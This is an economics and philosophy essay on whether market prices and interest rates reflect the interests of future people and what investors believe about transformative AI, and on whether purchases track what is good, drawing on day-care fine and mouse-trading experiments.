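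Most companies require a higher return than the government pays on its debt. Part of the difference covers the chance that a project will fail, which a public planner should allow for too. But Venkatesh also points out that managers may leave before a long project pays off, and that their rewards often depend on short-term results. These are better grounds for his claim than the bond rate.

His premise is most convincing for things that nobody can charge for, such as a stable climate or the survival of humanity. He imagines that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has a technology that would reduce the risk of extinction. If it considered only its shareholders' interests, it would use the technology only if their own improved chances of survival were worth the cost. Other living people would benefit whether or not they paid. Later people could not pay, and if humanity died out they would never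 exist, so no chain of owners could lead to them. The premise is much weaker for an ordinary forest with secure owners, because today's price includes part of what later people would pay.

*Ethics of the Far Future*, a reply to Venkatesh's earlier work, argues that it is a mistake to infer anti-capitalism from concern for the far future. Cowen gives a more specific reply: capitalism's fast growth compounds, making later people much better off. Venkatesh doubts that capitalism deserves all the credit for past growth, or that more growth will always improve welfare. He also cites MacAskill's calculation that growth of 2 per cent a year cannot last 10,000 years, because it would require 10^19 times the present world economy for every atom in the galaxy. Valuable growth could still continue for a long time before reaching such limits. But growth that makes later people rich does nothing to protect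 them from extinction, and may increase the risk.

Venkatesh's weaker conclusion, that governments should tax long-lasting harms and pay for long-lasting shared goods, follows from later people's inability to bid in today's markets. Goldstein and Salib also want these policies. His stronger conclusion needs evidence that another system would do this better than capitalism. He thinks rich owners would resist the necessary taxes, while later people cannot vote or strike to demand them. But he admits that later people couldn't do so under a non-capitalist democracy either. His argument therefore relies on living voters being more generous towards the future than owners who must make a profit. Some voters are, but others would rather have lower taxes, and he doesn't show which group would prevail.

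### Owners who live for millennia

Goldstein and Salib list discounting among the market failures that matter for the far future, and they expect longer lives to help. Someone who expects to live for millennia has a selfish reason to care about the distant future, because she will be living in it. She would worry about slow climate damage that people with eighty-year lives might ignore.

Longer lives would reduce only the discounting that comes from expecting to die, and people could still be impatient. Someone with a *δ* of 2 per cent gives her own welfare in 500 years about 1/20,000 of the weight she gives her welfare now.

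Even a perfectly patient woman would be saving for herself rather than for people born later. She might buy fuel to keep herself comfortable in the year 5000 and keep everyone else from using it. Longer lives could also reduce how much people not yet born will be able to bid. At present, owners die and their wealth eventually passes to people born later. If owners stopped dying, newcomers would have to earn their wealth or receive it as a gift, and if machines did most of the work, newcomers might have little to sell.

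Goldstein and Salib partly grant this. They write that selfish, long-lived people will prefer private investments whose gains they can keep, and that these help only the investors. But they add that some investments, such as research, also benefit other people. Many economists believe that discoveries drive growth, and long-lived investors would live to enjoy more of that growth.

This would help people born later, but only as a side effect. Suppose a project would protect the climate for 10 billion long-lived people and 90 billion born later. If everyone would benefit equally, the living would have a selfish reason to count only a tenth of the total benefit. They would also have to agree on how to share the cost, and each could hope that the others would pay. Where the interests of the living and the unborn conflict, for example over how much fuel to leave, longer lives would give the living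 more reason to keep the fuel for themselves.

### Will patient owners inherit the future?

Another reply is that markets may correct for impatience on their own, because patient people save more and end up owning more. The economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out conditions under which this happens. They assume complete markets, in which people can borrow against future income and insure against every event, and total resources that neither vanish nor grow without limit. If everyone also forecasts accurately, wealth moves towards the most patient owners, whatever their attitudes to risk.

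The effect is easiest to see with logarithmic utility, for which it also holds in a growing economy. Let *β* be an owner's yearly discount factor, the weight she gives next year's welfare relative to this year's, so that *β* = 1/(1 + *δ*). If she lives off her wealth, her best plan is to consume a fraction 1 − *β* of it each year and save the rest. Two owners who earn the same return *R* (the amount each saved dollar becomes after a year) then multiply their wealth by *β*₁*R* and *β*₂*R*. The return cancels out when we compare them, and after *t* years the ratio of their fortunes has changed by a factor of

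(*β*₁/*β*₂)^*t*

If the discount factors are 0.99 and 0.97, the patient owner saves 99 per cent of her wealth each year and her rival saves 97 per cent. Starting from equal fortunes, she is about 8 times as rich after a century and about 730 million times as rich after a millennium. Even if she starts with a thousandth of her rival's wealth, she catches up in about 340 years. By then, her patience also strongly affects the interest rate. As her share of the economy approaches 100 per cent, the *δ* in the market's interest rate falls from about 3 per cent towards 1 per cent.

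This gives the second premise some support, since the market would come to discount distant benefits less steeply. But the process is slow, and faster growth would not speed it up, because it would raise both owners' returns equally. If people decide within decades of transformative AI who gets the resources of space, patient savers will have had little time to increase their share of wealth.

The conditions are also demanding. Suppose an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening each year. The impatient owner knows this, but the patient one thinks the chance is 60 per cent and spreads her investments accordingly. Compared with her rival, she gains 20 per cent when the event happens and loses 20 per cent when it doesn't. After one year of each, her relative wealth is 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it was. That 4 per cent loss cancels almost exactly what she gains over two years by saving more.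 Taxes, heirs who spend freely, governments that seize property and competition that rewards traits other than patience could have the same effect.

Philip Trammell, who wrote with Patel about inequality after automation, has applied similar reasoning to charity. If most savers are impatient, the interest rate includes a reward for waiting. A philanthropist who cares equally about people whenever they live earns that reward even though she doesn't mind waiting. On Nordhaus's figures, the reward is 1.5 percentage points a year, which alone would multiply her fund by about 20 over two centuries. Trammell argues that she should therefore often invest now and give later, unless she has an unusually good opportunity to help today or expects to lose control of the fund.

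Such a philanthropist comes closest to bidding on behalf of later people. She can buy a forest and keep it for them, or pay for research that nobody could sell to them. But she has to guess what they will want, and her successors must stay loyal to her purpose for longer than most institutions have lasted. Families can do something similar on a smaller scale. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that because interest rates have long been high and wages are far above subsistence, modest savings today could support many descendants if property stays secure. Those savings would protect the savers' descendants, but other people's descendants would have no claim on the money.

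In Blume and Easley's result, patient owners need not be benevolent. A woman who wants to feed people in the year 3000 and a man who wants to fill a moon with statues of himself can have the same discount factor. If they also earn equal returns, the ratio between their fortunes will never change. If such statue-builders owned nine times as much as such benefactors at the start, they would still own nine times as much at the end. Markets could therefore transfer wealth from impatient owners to patient ones for a thousand years without increasing the benevolent owners' share of the patient owners' wealth.

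## What market prices can say about transformative AI

Interest rates also reflect lenders' forecasts. Anyone who lends money for thirty years has to guess how rich she will be when the borrower repays her, so her beliefs about AI should affect the rate she accepts. If investors guess well, market prices could be useful forecasts whether or not markets serve good ends.

### Why fast growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

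As the Ramsey rule implies, people who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save, and those who expect humanity to be extinct by then have none. Both groups will lend less and borrow more. When many people do this, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) have to rise until enough people are willing to lend.

In *AGI and the EMH*, published in January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this reasoning to infer what investors believed about AI. They counted AI as transformative if it raised growth to about 30 per cent a year or wiped out humanity, and they thought real interest rates were far too low for investors to expect either soon. The 30-year real rate in the United States ended 2022 at 1.6 per cent, and Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real yield of −2.4 per cent in autumn 2021. They concluded that either transformative AI was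 probably decades away or investors were making an enormous mistake. They leaned towards the first explanation because of the efficient market hypothesis (EMH), which holds that prices already reflect all public information.

Under the Ramsey rule, with impatience of 1 per cent and logarithmic utility, if people were certain that growth would jump from 2 to 30 per cent, the real interest rate would rise from 3 to 31 per cent. Because nobody is certain, Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. The economy grows at 1.8 per cent until it arrives, and then there is a 15 per cent chance of extinction and an 85 per cent chance of 30 per cent growth.

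| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 |

The model gives a rate of 2.8 per cent even with no chance of transformative AI. That was well above the actual rate, so the differences between the rates in the table are more informative than the rates themselves.

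The same model shows that a government could not tell from soaring interest rates whether investors expect explosive growth or extinction. On the 45 per cent forecast, changing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0 to 100 per cent moves the 30-year rate only from 5.8 to 6.3 per cent. After ten years of 30 per cent growth, people would be about 14 times as rich, and a dollar would be worth only 7 per cent as much to them as it is now. After extinction it would be worth nothing, so the two outcomes look nearly the same to someone deciding whether to buy a bond.

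*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, a 2023 working paper by the same three authors, tests the link between growth and interest rates using data from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries. When expected growth rises by one percentage point, real rates rise by about half a point on average. But changes in expected growth explain at most a tenth of the variation in rates in these comparisons. The evidence about extinction is indirect. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

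The paper also describes exceptions. Rates can fall if AI makes growth faster but also much less certain, because people save to protect themselves against bad outcomes. Faster growth might leave rates unchanged if new goods keep giving rich people reasons to want more money, or if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's.

### Would anyone correct a wrong price?

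In *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, Jakob (2023) replies that traders who expect transformative AI can't profit by correcting interest rates that are too low. He imagines a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner will be dead or so rich that $100 makes no difference to her. Nobody who foresees this will buy the machine the day before, so nobody will buy it the day before that either. Its price therefore never rises above zero unless someone hopes to resell it to a buyer who overvalues it.

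A bet that interest rates will rise has the same problem unless rates rise well before AI arrives. The investor is therefore betting that other people will notice in time for her to enjoy her winnings. An investor who expects transformative AI can still spend more now, but Jakob argues that even the richest couldn't spend enough to move rates in a world with at least $500 trillion in assets. He thinks tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved. In his view, interest rates reflect what the upper middle class in the United States and Europe believes more than what the best-informed investors believe.

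Chow and colleagues had already answered part of this. They accepted that the bet fails if AI kills everyone before the market reacts, but pointed out that the benefit of borrowing doesn't depend on the market reacting. Someone who thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of extinction within a year can borrow $10 at zero interest and expect to repay $5 on average. They suggested that philanthropists who expect AI soon could borrow to pay for safety research.

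Borrowing gives people a reason to act on their beliefs, but often a weak one. A reader of the essay imagined a woman with $5 million to spend over fifty years who learns that there is a 50 per cent chance the world will end in five. At zero interest and with logarithmic utility, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for five years and $91,000 a year after that if she survives, instead of a steady $100,000. Although this nearly doubles her spending for the first five years, it benefits her only as much as spending 3 per cent more in every year she lives, a small reward for working out that the market is wrong. A philanthropist could gain more by her own standards, but only if someone will lend her large sums.

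Fast growth leaves more room for profitable bets. In a comment on Jakob's essay, the economist Caleb Maresca pointed out that a trillionaire might still want to be a quadrillionaire, perhaps to buy a galaxy that others couldn't afford. If so, traders would compete to place their bets early, and interest rates would rise before most people changed their saving. Jakob answered that the original argument depends on money losing most of its value, so its defenders can't also assume that people will want more of it.

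Jakob's objection is much stronger for extinction, after which money is worth nothing, than for growth. If growth makes a dollar worth 7 per cent as much in ten years, most people have good reason to save less, but a bet that pays twenty to one is still worth making.

Carl Shulman, Bostrom's co-author on digital minds, objected that investors who foresaw AI's progress had already made a lot of money, though from companies such as Nvidia rather than from interest rates. He knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it through AI shares and cheap mortgages. But he thought they controlled too little money to set prices, and that most investors did not share their expectation. If he was right, Chow and his co-authors correctly inferred in 2023 that the market did not expect transformative AI soon, but market prices may have been poor evidence of whether it was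 coming.

Such a market could mean that traders have considered transformative AI and doubt it, but it could equally mean that they haven't paid attention to it. One reader of the original essay suspected that traders had never assigned any probability to transformative AI. Another spent nearly two months trying to bet on higher interest rates with a December 2032 contract and found no sign that anyone was paying attention to that contract. When hardly anyone trades a contract, its price is poor evidence of what informed people think.

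### What bonds did when new models appeared

Another way to learn what investors believe is to watch how prices change when news comes out. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) do this with bond yields in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* A bond's yield is the annual return from buying it at today's price and holding it until it matures. When investors want a bond more, its price rises and its yield falls. The latest version of the study covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

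Yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Andrews and Farboodi then sorted the releases by how forecasts on the site Metaculus changed. Forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the 17 releases where the expected date moved earlier.

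Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates to see whether chance could explain the falls. They also adjusted for the number of bonds they tested. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 4 per cent of the time with a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time with a window of 30 days, so the strength of the evidence depends somewhat on the window chosen.

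The falls are also in the wrong direction if investors are starting to expect explosive growth or extinction. In Andrews and Farboodi's simplest model, the average release would explain the fall only if it lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by about 0.1 points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to a drop of 1.5 points in expected annual growth or 3 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. Three years of increasingly capable models seem unlikely to have made investors so much less hopeful about growth, or so much less worried about extinction.

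Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations. AI might make owners of risky assets richer while households that buy safe bonds expect to become poorer and so save more. The gains might go to wealthy people who save much of them, which would increase demand for safe assets. Or AI might improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer, although the price of insurance against a US default showed no clear pattern around the releases. Yields could fall for any of these reasons even if investors expected growth to speed up.

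In theory, transformative AI could either raise or lower interest rates. In a model by Maresca (2025), households that expect transformative AI value wealth partly for the strategic advantage it will give them, and interest rates rise well before the technology arrives. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of his later paper, in which AI raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return that compensates investors for the risk of holding shares grows from 6 per cent to over 20. If the economy resembles this second model, low rates are much weaker evidence against transformative AI.

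The choice of releases matters too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, covering 23 open and 24 closed models in total. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may have been reacting to who would profit from AI rather than to how powerful it was becoming, unless the release dates coincided with other news. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between releases that brought forecasts of general AI forward and those that pushed them back. His study and Andrews and Farboodi's give some reason to think that AI news moves bond prices, but much less reason to accept any particular explanation.

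Real interest rates have risen since Chow and his co-authors first wrote about them. In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that many estimates of the US natural rate (the short-term real rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances) rose by about one percentage point after 2020. The earlier model predicts a similar rise in the 30-year rate for a 20 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043, so the increase could be read as a sign that investors had started to take the possibility seriously.

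But when Christensen and Rudebusch added up the movements in the three days around each major AI release, they found that the natural rate had fallen by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. It rose at other times. News about government borrowing accounted for about a fifth of the increase and the central bank's meetings for none, so they call the rise a puzzle. Their estimates stop at the end of 2025, and investors may also learn about AI between releases. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded that March, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

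### Why AI shares might be expensive

Chow and colleagues think share prices are harder to interpret, although they look like a more direct forecast. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, discounted to the present. Faster growth raises the dividends, but under the Ramsey rule it also raises the discount rate. With logarithmic utility, the two effects cancel exactly for the average share. If an extra dollar loses value faster than that as people get richer, the average share price falls. Shares in AI companies might still do better than average, but the company that builds transformative AI might not sell shares to the public, or a government might seize its profits. Neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved much more than usual around the releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied.

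Investors might also buy AI shares as insurance against AI making them poorer. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) describes an AI breakthrough that makes the economy 50 per cent larger but halves the typical household's share of it, leaving the household with 25 per cent less to consume. A dollar is then worth about three times as much to the household as before. Shares in AI companies pay more after the breakthrough, so they offset some of the household's loss. The insurance is only partial because markets are incomplete. Households cannot buy the founders' stakes, or shares in companies that don't exist yet.

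If the breakthrough has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, AI shares in this model sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If there is also a 20 per cent chance that a breakthrough causes extinction, these figures fall to 20.5 and 12.0, because shares bought as insurance are no use to investors who have died. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from his outline, and he warns that one proposition is wrong as written, though it concerns whether households would block AI development, not what they would pay for shares. The figures depend on assumptions chosen for illustration, so they don't show how much of the actual price of AI shares comes from fear. But they do show that AI shares can be expensive even if their buyers don't expect AI to make them better off.

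### Why no security can pay out after extinction

A security that paid $1,000 if humanity went extinct would be worthless to its buyer however likely extinction was, because nobody would be left to pay or collect. The nearest thing to a bet on extinction is a loan. Someone who expects extinction can borrow money now and will have to repay it only if she is wrong, but if she is right, she gains only what she can do with the money before extinction.

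Market prices would leave out most of what extinction would destroy, even if investors were well informed and pessimistic. In the basic model of Chow and colleagues, the end of humanity affects saving in the same way as the saver's own death. The interest rate therefore reflects the loss of everyone who might have lived after her only to the extent that she cares about them and thinks saving less now would help.

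Andrews and Farboodi use this limit to test whether changing fears of extinction can fully explain the fall in yields. They compare an ordinary bond with an inflation-linked bond due on the same day. Both are worthless if humanity is extinct by then, so a change in the chance of extinction alters both prices in the same proportion and leaves their ratio unchanged. The ratio did change around the releases, especially for long-term bonds, so these fears cannot be the full explanation. For the same reason, investors' views about extinction don't affect the price of one future payment relative to another due on the same day.

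### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a form of government that would use markets only for forecasting. Voters would elect representatives to define a measure of national welfare, which might combine income, health, leisure and anything else voters cared about. Traders would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect this measure, and a policy would become law if market prices implied that welfare would be higher with it than without it. The values would come from outside the market, so the suffering of caged hens would count if voters chose to include it. A trader who thought the measure foolish could still make money by predicting it.

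In a simple version, the government publishes a welfare score from 0 to 100. In one market, traders bet on what the score will be if the government adopts a policy, and the organisers cancel these bets if it doesn't. In a second market, the bets stand only if the government rejects the policy. The two prices are forecasts of the score with and without the policy, so the difference between them appears to be the policy's effect.

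The main objection is that governments often adopt policies for reasons connected with how well things would go without them. Suppose a government is considering a railway that would lower the score by 5 points in any circumstances. The economy is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. Officials will see unpublished tax figures before they decide, and everyone knows they will build the railway only if the figures are good.

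| Economy | Score without the railway | Score with the railway | Government's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80 | 75 | Build |
| Weak | 40 | 35 | Don't build |

Bets on the score with the railway stand only if the economy is strong, so their price is 75, while bets on the score without it stand only if the economy is weak, so their price is 40. The railway lowers the score by 5 points, but the difference in prices makes it seem to add 35. The traders have correctly predicted the score in the cases where the government builds, but the government needs to know what difference building makes.

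Hanson replies that the problem arises when decision-makers know something the traders don't, and that this can be fixed. Officials could trade in the market or publish the tax figures, and the government could decide at an announced time, immediately after reading the prices. Traders who knew the economy was strong would expect a score of 75 with the railway and 80 without it. If they knew it was weak, they would expect 35 with the railway and 40 without it. The government would reject the railway in both cases.

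He also suggests making a small share of decisions at random. If bets stood only when a coin toss had decided whether to build the railway, the expected score would be 55 with the railway and 60 without it, which gives the true difference of −5. But if all the usual bets stood as well, and the coin decided only one case in ten, the prices would be 73 and 42, nearly as misleading as before. Cancelling nine bets in ten would remove the bias but leave traders with much less reason to do research. The government would also sometimes have to build a railway that it knew was a bad idea. That may be acceptable for the sake of better forecasts about railways, but not for a policy that could do irreversible harm.

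The payoff problem also affects futarchy. Suppose policy A would score 100 if humanity survives but carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction, which voters have scored as 0. Policy B would score 95 with no such risk. The expected score is 90 for A and 95 for B. But if traders settle their bets when the government publishes the score, they will win or lose money only if humanity survives. They will therefore price A at 100 and B at 95, and the government will adopt A.

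Giving extinction a lower score wouldn't help, because no trader would lose money on it. Voters could instead include something people can measure while they are alive, such as a yearly estimate of extinction risk by a panel of experts. Traders would then forecast the panel's opinion, and the government would rely on the panel for the one judgement the market could not supply.

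## Whether what people buy tracks what is good

Suppose a woman who sleeps badly pays $40 for a syrup made from wild orchids. We can infer that she wanted it more than anything else she could have bought with the money. But the purchase could still be bad in several ways. If she had read the clinical trials, she would have known that the syrup works no better than sugar water and kept her $40. She would sleep better if she stopped taking her phone to bed, but she already knows this and doesn't want to stop. And the suppliers dug up a meadow to get the orchids, which may have been a loss even if nobody would ever have visited it.

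So what a person chooses can differ from what she would choose if she were informed, from what is good for her, and from what is good without being good for anyone in particular. The third premise, that what people buy tracks what is good, is true only if these differences are small. Giving everyone the same amount to spend would not remove any of them.

### From choice to value

Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for the preferences they infer from people's choices. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object in *Full-Stack Alignment* that these mix a person's values with everything else that affects her behaviour, including impulse, addiction and social pressure. A woman who puts her career ahead of her family makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or afraid of what her colleagues would think.

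The usual solution is to count only the preferences she would have if she knew the facts and were thinking clearly. Some economists, for example, exclude choices that people make while addicted. AI could make this practical, since an assistant could read the trials of the syrup before its user bought any, and that is a good reason to expect purchases to improve. But Edelman and colleagues argue that this solution depends on judgements that can't be derived from preferences, such as what counts as full information and which conditions disqualify a choice. If a widow sells her house a month after the funeral, grief may have distorted her judgement or shown her what she cares about, and more data about her choices won't settle which.

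Even when people are fully informed, what they want may not be good for them, depending on what welfare is. If welfare is getting what one wants, the woman with the phone is making a mistake only if she would give it up on reflection. If welfare is pleasure, she is worse off whenever she loses more pleasure to tired mornings than she gains from late evenings, whatever she wants. Some philosophers think instead that things such as health, knowledge and friendship are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

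While people are poor, theories of welfare mostly recommend the same purchases, because food and medicine help with almost anything. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that this agreement will probably break down as people grow richer and can pursue more specific goals. A life designed for the most pleasure might become unvarying bliss with hardly any wants, which would seem bad to someone who thinks welfare is getting what one wants. They compare this to two people who set off from the same spot and must still be close after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles. If they are right, markets may have served most theories of welfare fairly well so far, but that is weak evidence of how they would do in an economy hundreds of times larger.

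Some things may also be good without being good for anyone. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last man alive destroying every plant and animal he could. Many people think this would be wrong, even though nobody would be left to miss them. Such value, like the suffering of caged hens, affects prices only through people who care about it, for example if a conservation charity outbids the syrup company for the orchid meadow.

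People may also make different choices in markets than in more public-spirited settings. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) endorses this view, which comes from the philosopher Mark Sagoff. His best-known example is a ski resort that Disney planned to build in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of his students had any plans to hike in the valley as it was, and many said they would visit the resort, so a developer who counted likely customers would have found plenty of demand. But nearly all the students thought it would be wrong to build there.

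An economist could reply by asking the students what they would pay to keep the valley wild and adding that amount to the calculation. Sagoff disagreed with this approach because he thought the students were making a claim about what the country should do, rather than reporting something they wanted for themselves. In his view, whether such a claim is right depends on the reasons for it, not on how much its supporters would pay.

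### Are some things degraded by being for sale?

In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson argued more broadly that people properly value different things in different ways. They respect persons, love their children, admire works of art and use tools. To use something is to treat it as a means to one's own ends, and markets suit things properly valued this way. A buyer and a seller need not care about each other's interests beyond the deal. The seller doesn't ask whether the buyer's want is worthy, and a dissatisfied customer leaves instead of trying to change how the shop is run.

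These norms work well for buying shoes, but someone who followed them with her friends would soon lose those friends. Anderson also applied the argument to commercial surrogacy, in which a woman is paid to bear a child for someone else. The contract requires her to suppress any love she comes to feel for the child, so it treats her pregnancy as ordinary labour. A higher fee would not meet Anderson's objection, which is that respect and love differ in kind from what bids measure.

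In *What Money Can't Buy* (2012), the philosopher Michael Sandel separated two objections to markets. The first is that they can be unfair, as when a poor man sells a kidney because he is desperate. Redistribution could answer this objection. The second is that buying and selling can corrupt a good, which would remain a problem even if everyone were equally rich. Some goods are lost when they are sold. A person who pays for a friend gets only a companion, and one who buys a Nobel medal doesn't get the honour. Payment may also make a good worse without destroying it. A child who is paid $2 for each book she finishes may read more books but come to think of reading as a chore.

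Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski reply in *Markets Without Limits* (2016) that if people may do something for free, they may do it for money. Selling child pornography is wrong, for example, but the sale is not what makes it wrong, since giving it away is equally wrong. They also argue that many complaints about markets are really about how a particular market works, and that better rules could meet them. To the objection that payment is insulting, they reply that the meaning of money varies from place to place. By their account, a Merina husband in Madagascar shows respect for his wife by giving her money after sex, which would be an insult in many other countries. They think a society that finds paying for kidneys degrading should change its attitude and allow the payments if they would save lives.

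This is a strong argument against banning sales, but the third premise requires more than that sales be allowed. A market in kidneys could be acceptable even if nobody could tell from the price how much a donor's generosity was worth. Anderson could be right about what prices leave out even if she is wrong about which markets to forbid. Sandel also fears that payment changes how people behave, which is a question for experiments.

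### Fines at the day-care centre

The best-known experiment took place in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. The centres closed at four o'clock, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with their children. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded late arrivals for four weeks and then introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres. Parents more than ten minutes late had to pay 10 shekels per child, about $2.70 at the time, when a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The fine was removed after twelve weeks. The averages below come from their data.

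| Late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Parents' lateness doubled after day-care centers began fining them for it, and it stayed high after the fine ended. Gneezy and Rustichini repeated their experiment over 18 weeks in *The Second Day-Care Center Study* (2005), recording each family separately. Lateness rose again, and it rose further after the fine ended. It increased most among families who had already been late most often.

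Sandel's followers would say that the fine turned a favour into a service. On this view, parents had thought the teacher was generous and felt they shouldn't abuse her patience, but now they could buy her time with a clear conscience. Gneezy and Rustichini offer this explanation, but they give equal weight to another that doesn't involve guilt. The contract had not specified a penalty for lateness, so parents may have feared something serious, such as losing their child's place. A fine of 10 shekels suggested that nothing worse would happen. Both explanations fit the data, and Gneezy and Rustichini say they cannot rule out either. Later accounts often emphasise the first. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2019), for example, describe Gneezy and Rustichini's explanation as the fine turning extra care into a commodity.

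A French city that fined late parents in its own day-care centres did not see the same result. Its fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. But the city also appealed to parents' consciences by telling them about the trouble that lateness caused the staff, and it could exclude a child as a last resort, so its experience doesn't settle the question either.

It is also unclear whether the extra lateness in Haifa was bad. If another quarter of an hour was worth 30 shekels to a parent and cost the teacher only 5, letting the parent buy it would have been an improvement. But the fines went to the centres' owners, and the teachers who stayed late got nothing. Nobody measured what the delays were worth to the parents or what they cost the teachers. The experiments do show that a small charge can change how people understand a situation, so their behaviour after the charge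 is not a reliable measure of what they wanted before it.

### The price of a mouse

In *Morals and Markets* (2013), the economists Armin Falk and Nora Szech tested whether trading makes people more willing to harm a third party. They used surplus laboratory mice that would be killed unless a participant's decision saved them. Some participants decided alone whether to take €10 and let a mouse die. Others bargained in pairs over how to divide €20. If they reached a deal, the mouse died, and if they didn't, it lived and neither was paid. In a third version, seven buyers and nine sellers traded in a larger market. According to Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral*, 46 per cent of the people who decided alone took the money, while 72 per cent of sellers in the pairs and 76 per cent in the larger market would let a mouse die for €10 or less. When Falk and Szech replaced the mice with coupons,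 people who traded behaved about the same as people who decided alone.

Falk and Szech thought that traders share their guilt with the person they trade with. In a 2013 University of Bonn press release, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values*, they added that traders in a large market can tell themselves that someone else will make the deal if they don't. This is sometimes true, because one seller's refusal may not prevent any harm when many others are willing to sell.

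But the people who decided alone decided only once, while the traders played ten rounds, and Falk and Szech counted the lowest price each seller accepted in any of them. The extra rounds could raise the figure even if trading had no effect. If 46 per cent of people would always take €10, and each of the others had a 6 per cent chance of accepting it in any one round, about 71 per cent would have accepted at least once after ten rounds.

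Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, tested this by varying trade and repetition separately. Participants could have the experimenters give 60 Swiss francs to a charity, enough for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. Some pairs bargained over how to split 20 francs between them, and a deal cancelled the donation. In other pairs, one person alone decided which splits to accept, so both versions affected two people's earnings. Some participants did this once and others ten times. In a separate group of 62 people asked to guess how most others would judge someone who took the money, 61 expected disapproval.

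Bartling and colleagues got the same result as Falk and Szech when they compared one decision made alone with ten rounds of trading. But when they compared people who had played the same number of rounds, they found no evidence that trading eroded moral values, though repetition did. They reached the same conclusion in the version published in 2023.

Bargaining was not to blame in this experiment, but the result is less reassuring about shopping. Someone who refuses to buy eggs from caged hens has to refuse again every week. If people tend to give in eventually, a market that keeps offering the cheap eggs will sell them to many people who disapprove of cages. The same would be true of any system that kept repeating the temptation, including a state shop.

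All these experiments also depend on design choices that other researchers might have made differently. For *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Christoph Huber and colleagues invited research teams to design experiments on whether competition makes people behave less morally, then picked 45 of the designs at random and ran them online with 18,123 participants. On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person from the competitive groups will have behaved worse than a randomly chosen person from the other groups about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition made no difference. The results varied between designs by much more than chance would explain, so a single experiment, even a famous one, is a poor guide to how competition affects moral behaviour in general.

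Markets might affect people differently in whole societies than in laboratories, since people who trade for a living need a reputation for honesty. Bartling and colleagues cite research across cultures in which people in societies with more market trade showed more concern for fairness. That is only a correlation, and fair-minded societies may find it easier to develop markets. But together with Huber's small average effect, it makes it hard to argue that markets in general corrupt the people who use them. None of this evidence shows that people buy what is good, because a kind person can still waste money.

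### When sellers can shape wants

A company can make money by meeting wants people already have or by creating wants for its products. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if an industry creates the wants it satisfies, satisfying them is no great achievement. Hayek replied in 1961 that people learn nearly all their wants from others. The taste for novels, for example, is learned, and a novelist who helps to create it does her readers no harm. He added that each producer is only one influence among many, so none of them can decide what people will want.

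Hayek was right that a learned want can be worth having, but his point about producers may not hold for AI. An advertiser in 1961 showed everyone the same poster, but an AI system can talk to each customer every day, remember what she says and keep trying new approaches until one works. Suppose a woman would pay $5 a month for a video app. If the company spends $2 a month on AI that learns how to hold her attention, it can raise what she would pay to $15 and then charge her $12. She gains $3 a month judged by her new wants but loses $7 judged by her old ones. Either way, the company's monthly income after paying for the AI rises from at most $5 to $10. The two welfare theorems can't be used to decide whether she is better off, because they take people's wants as given.

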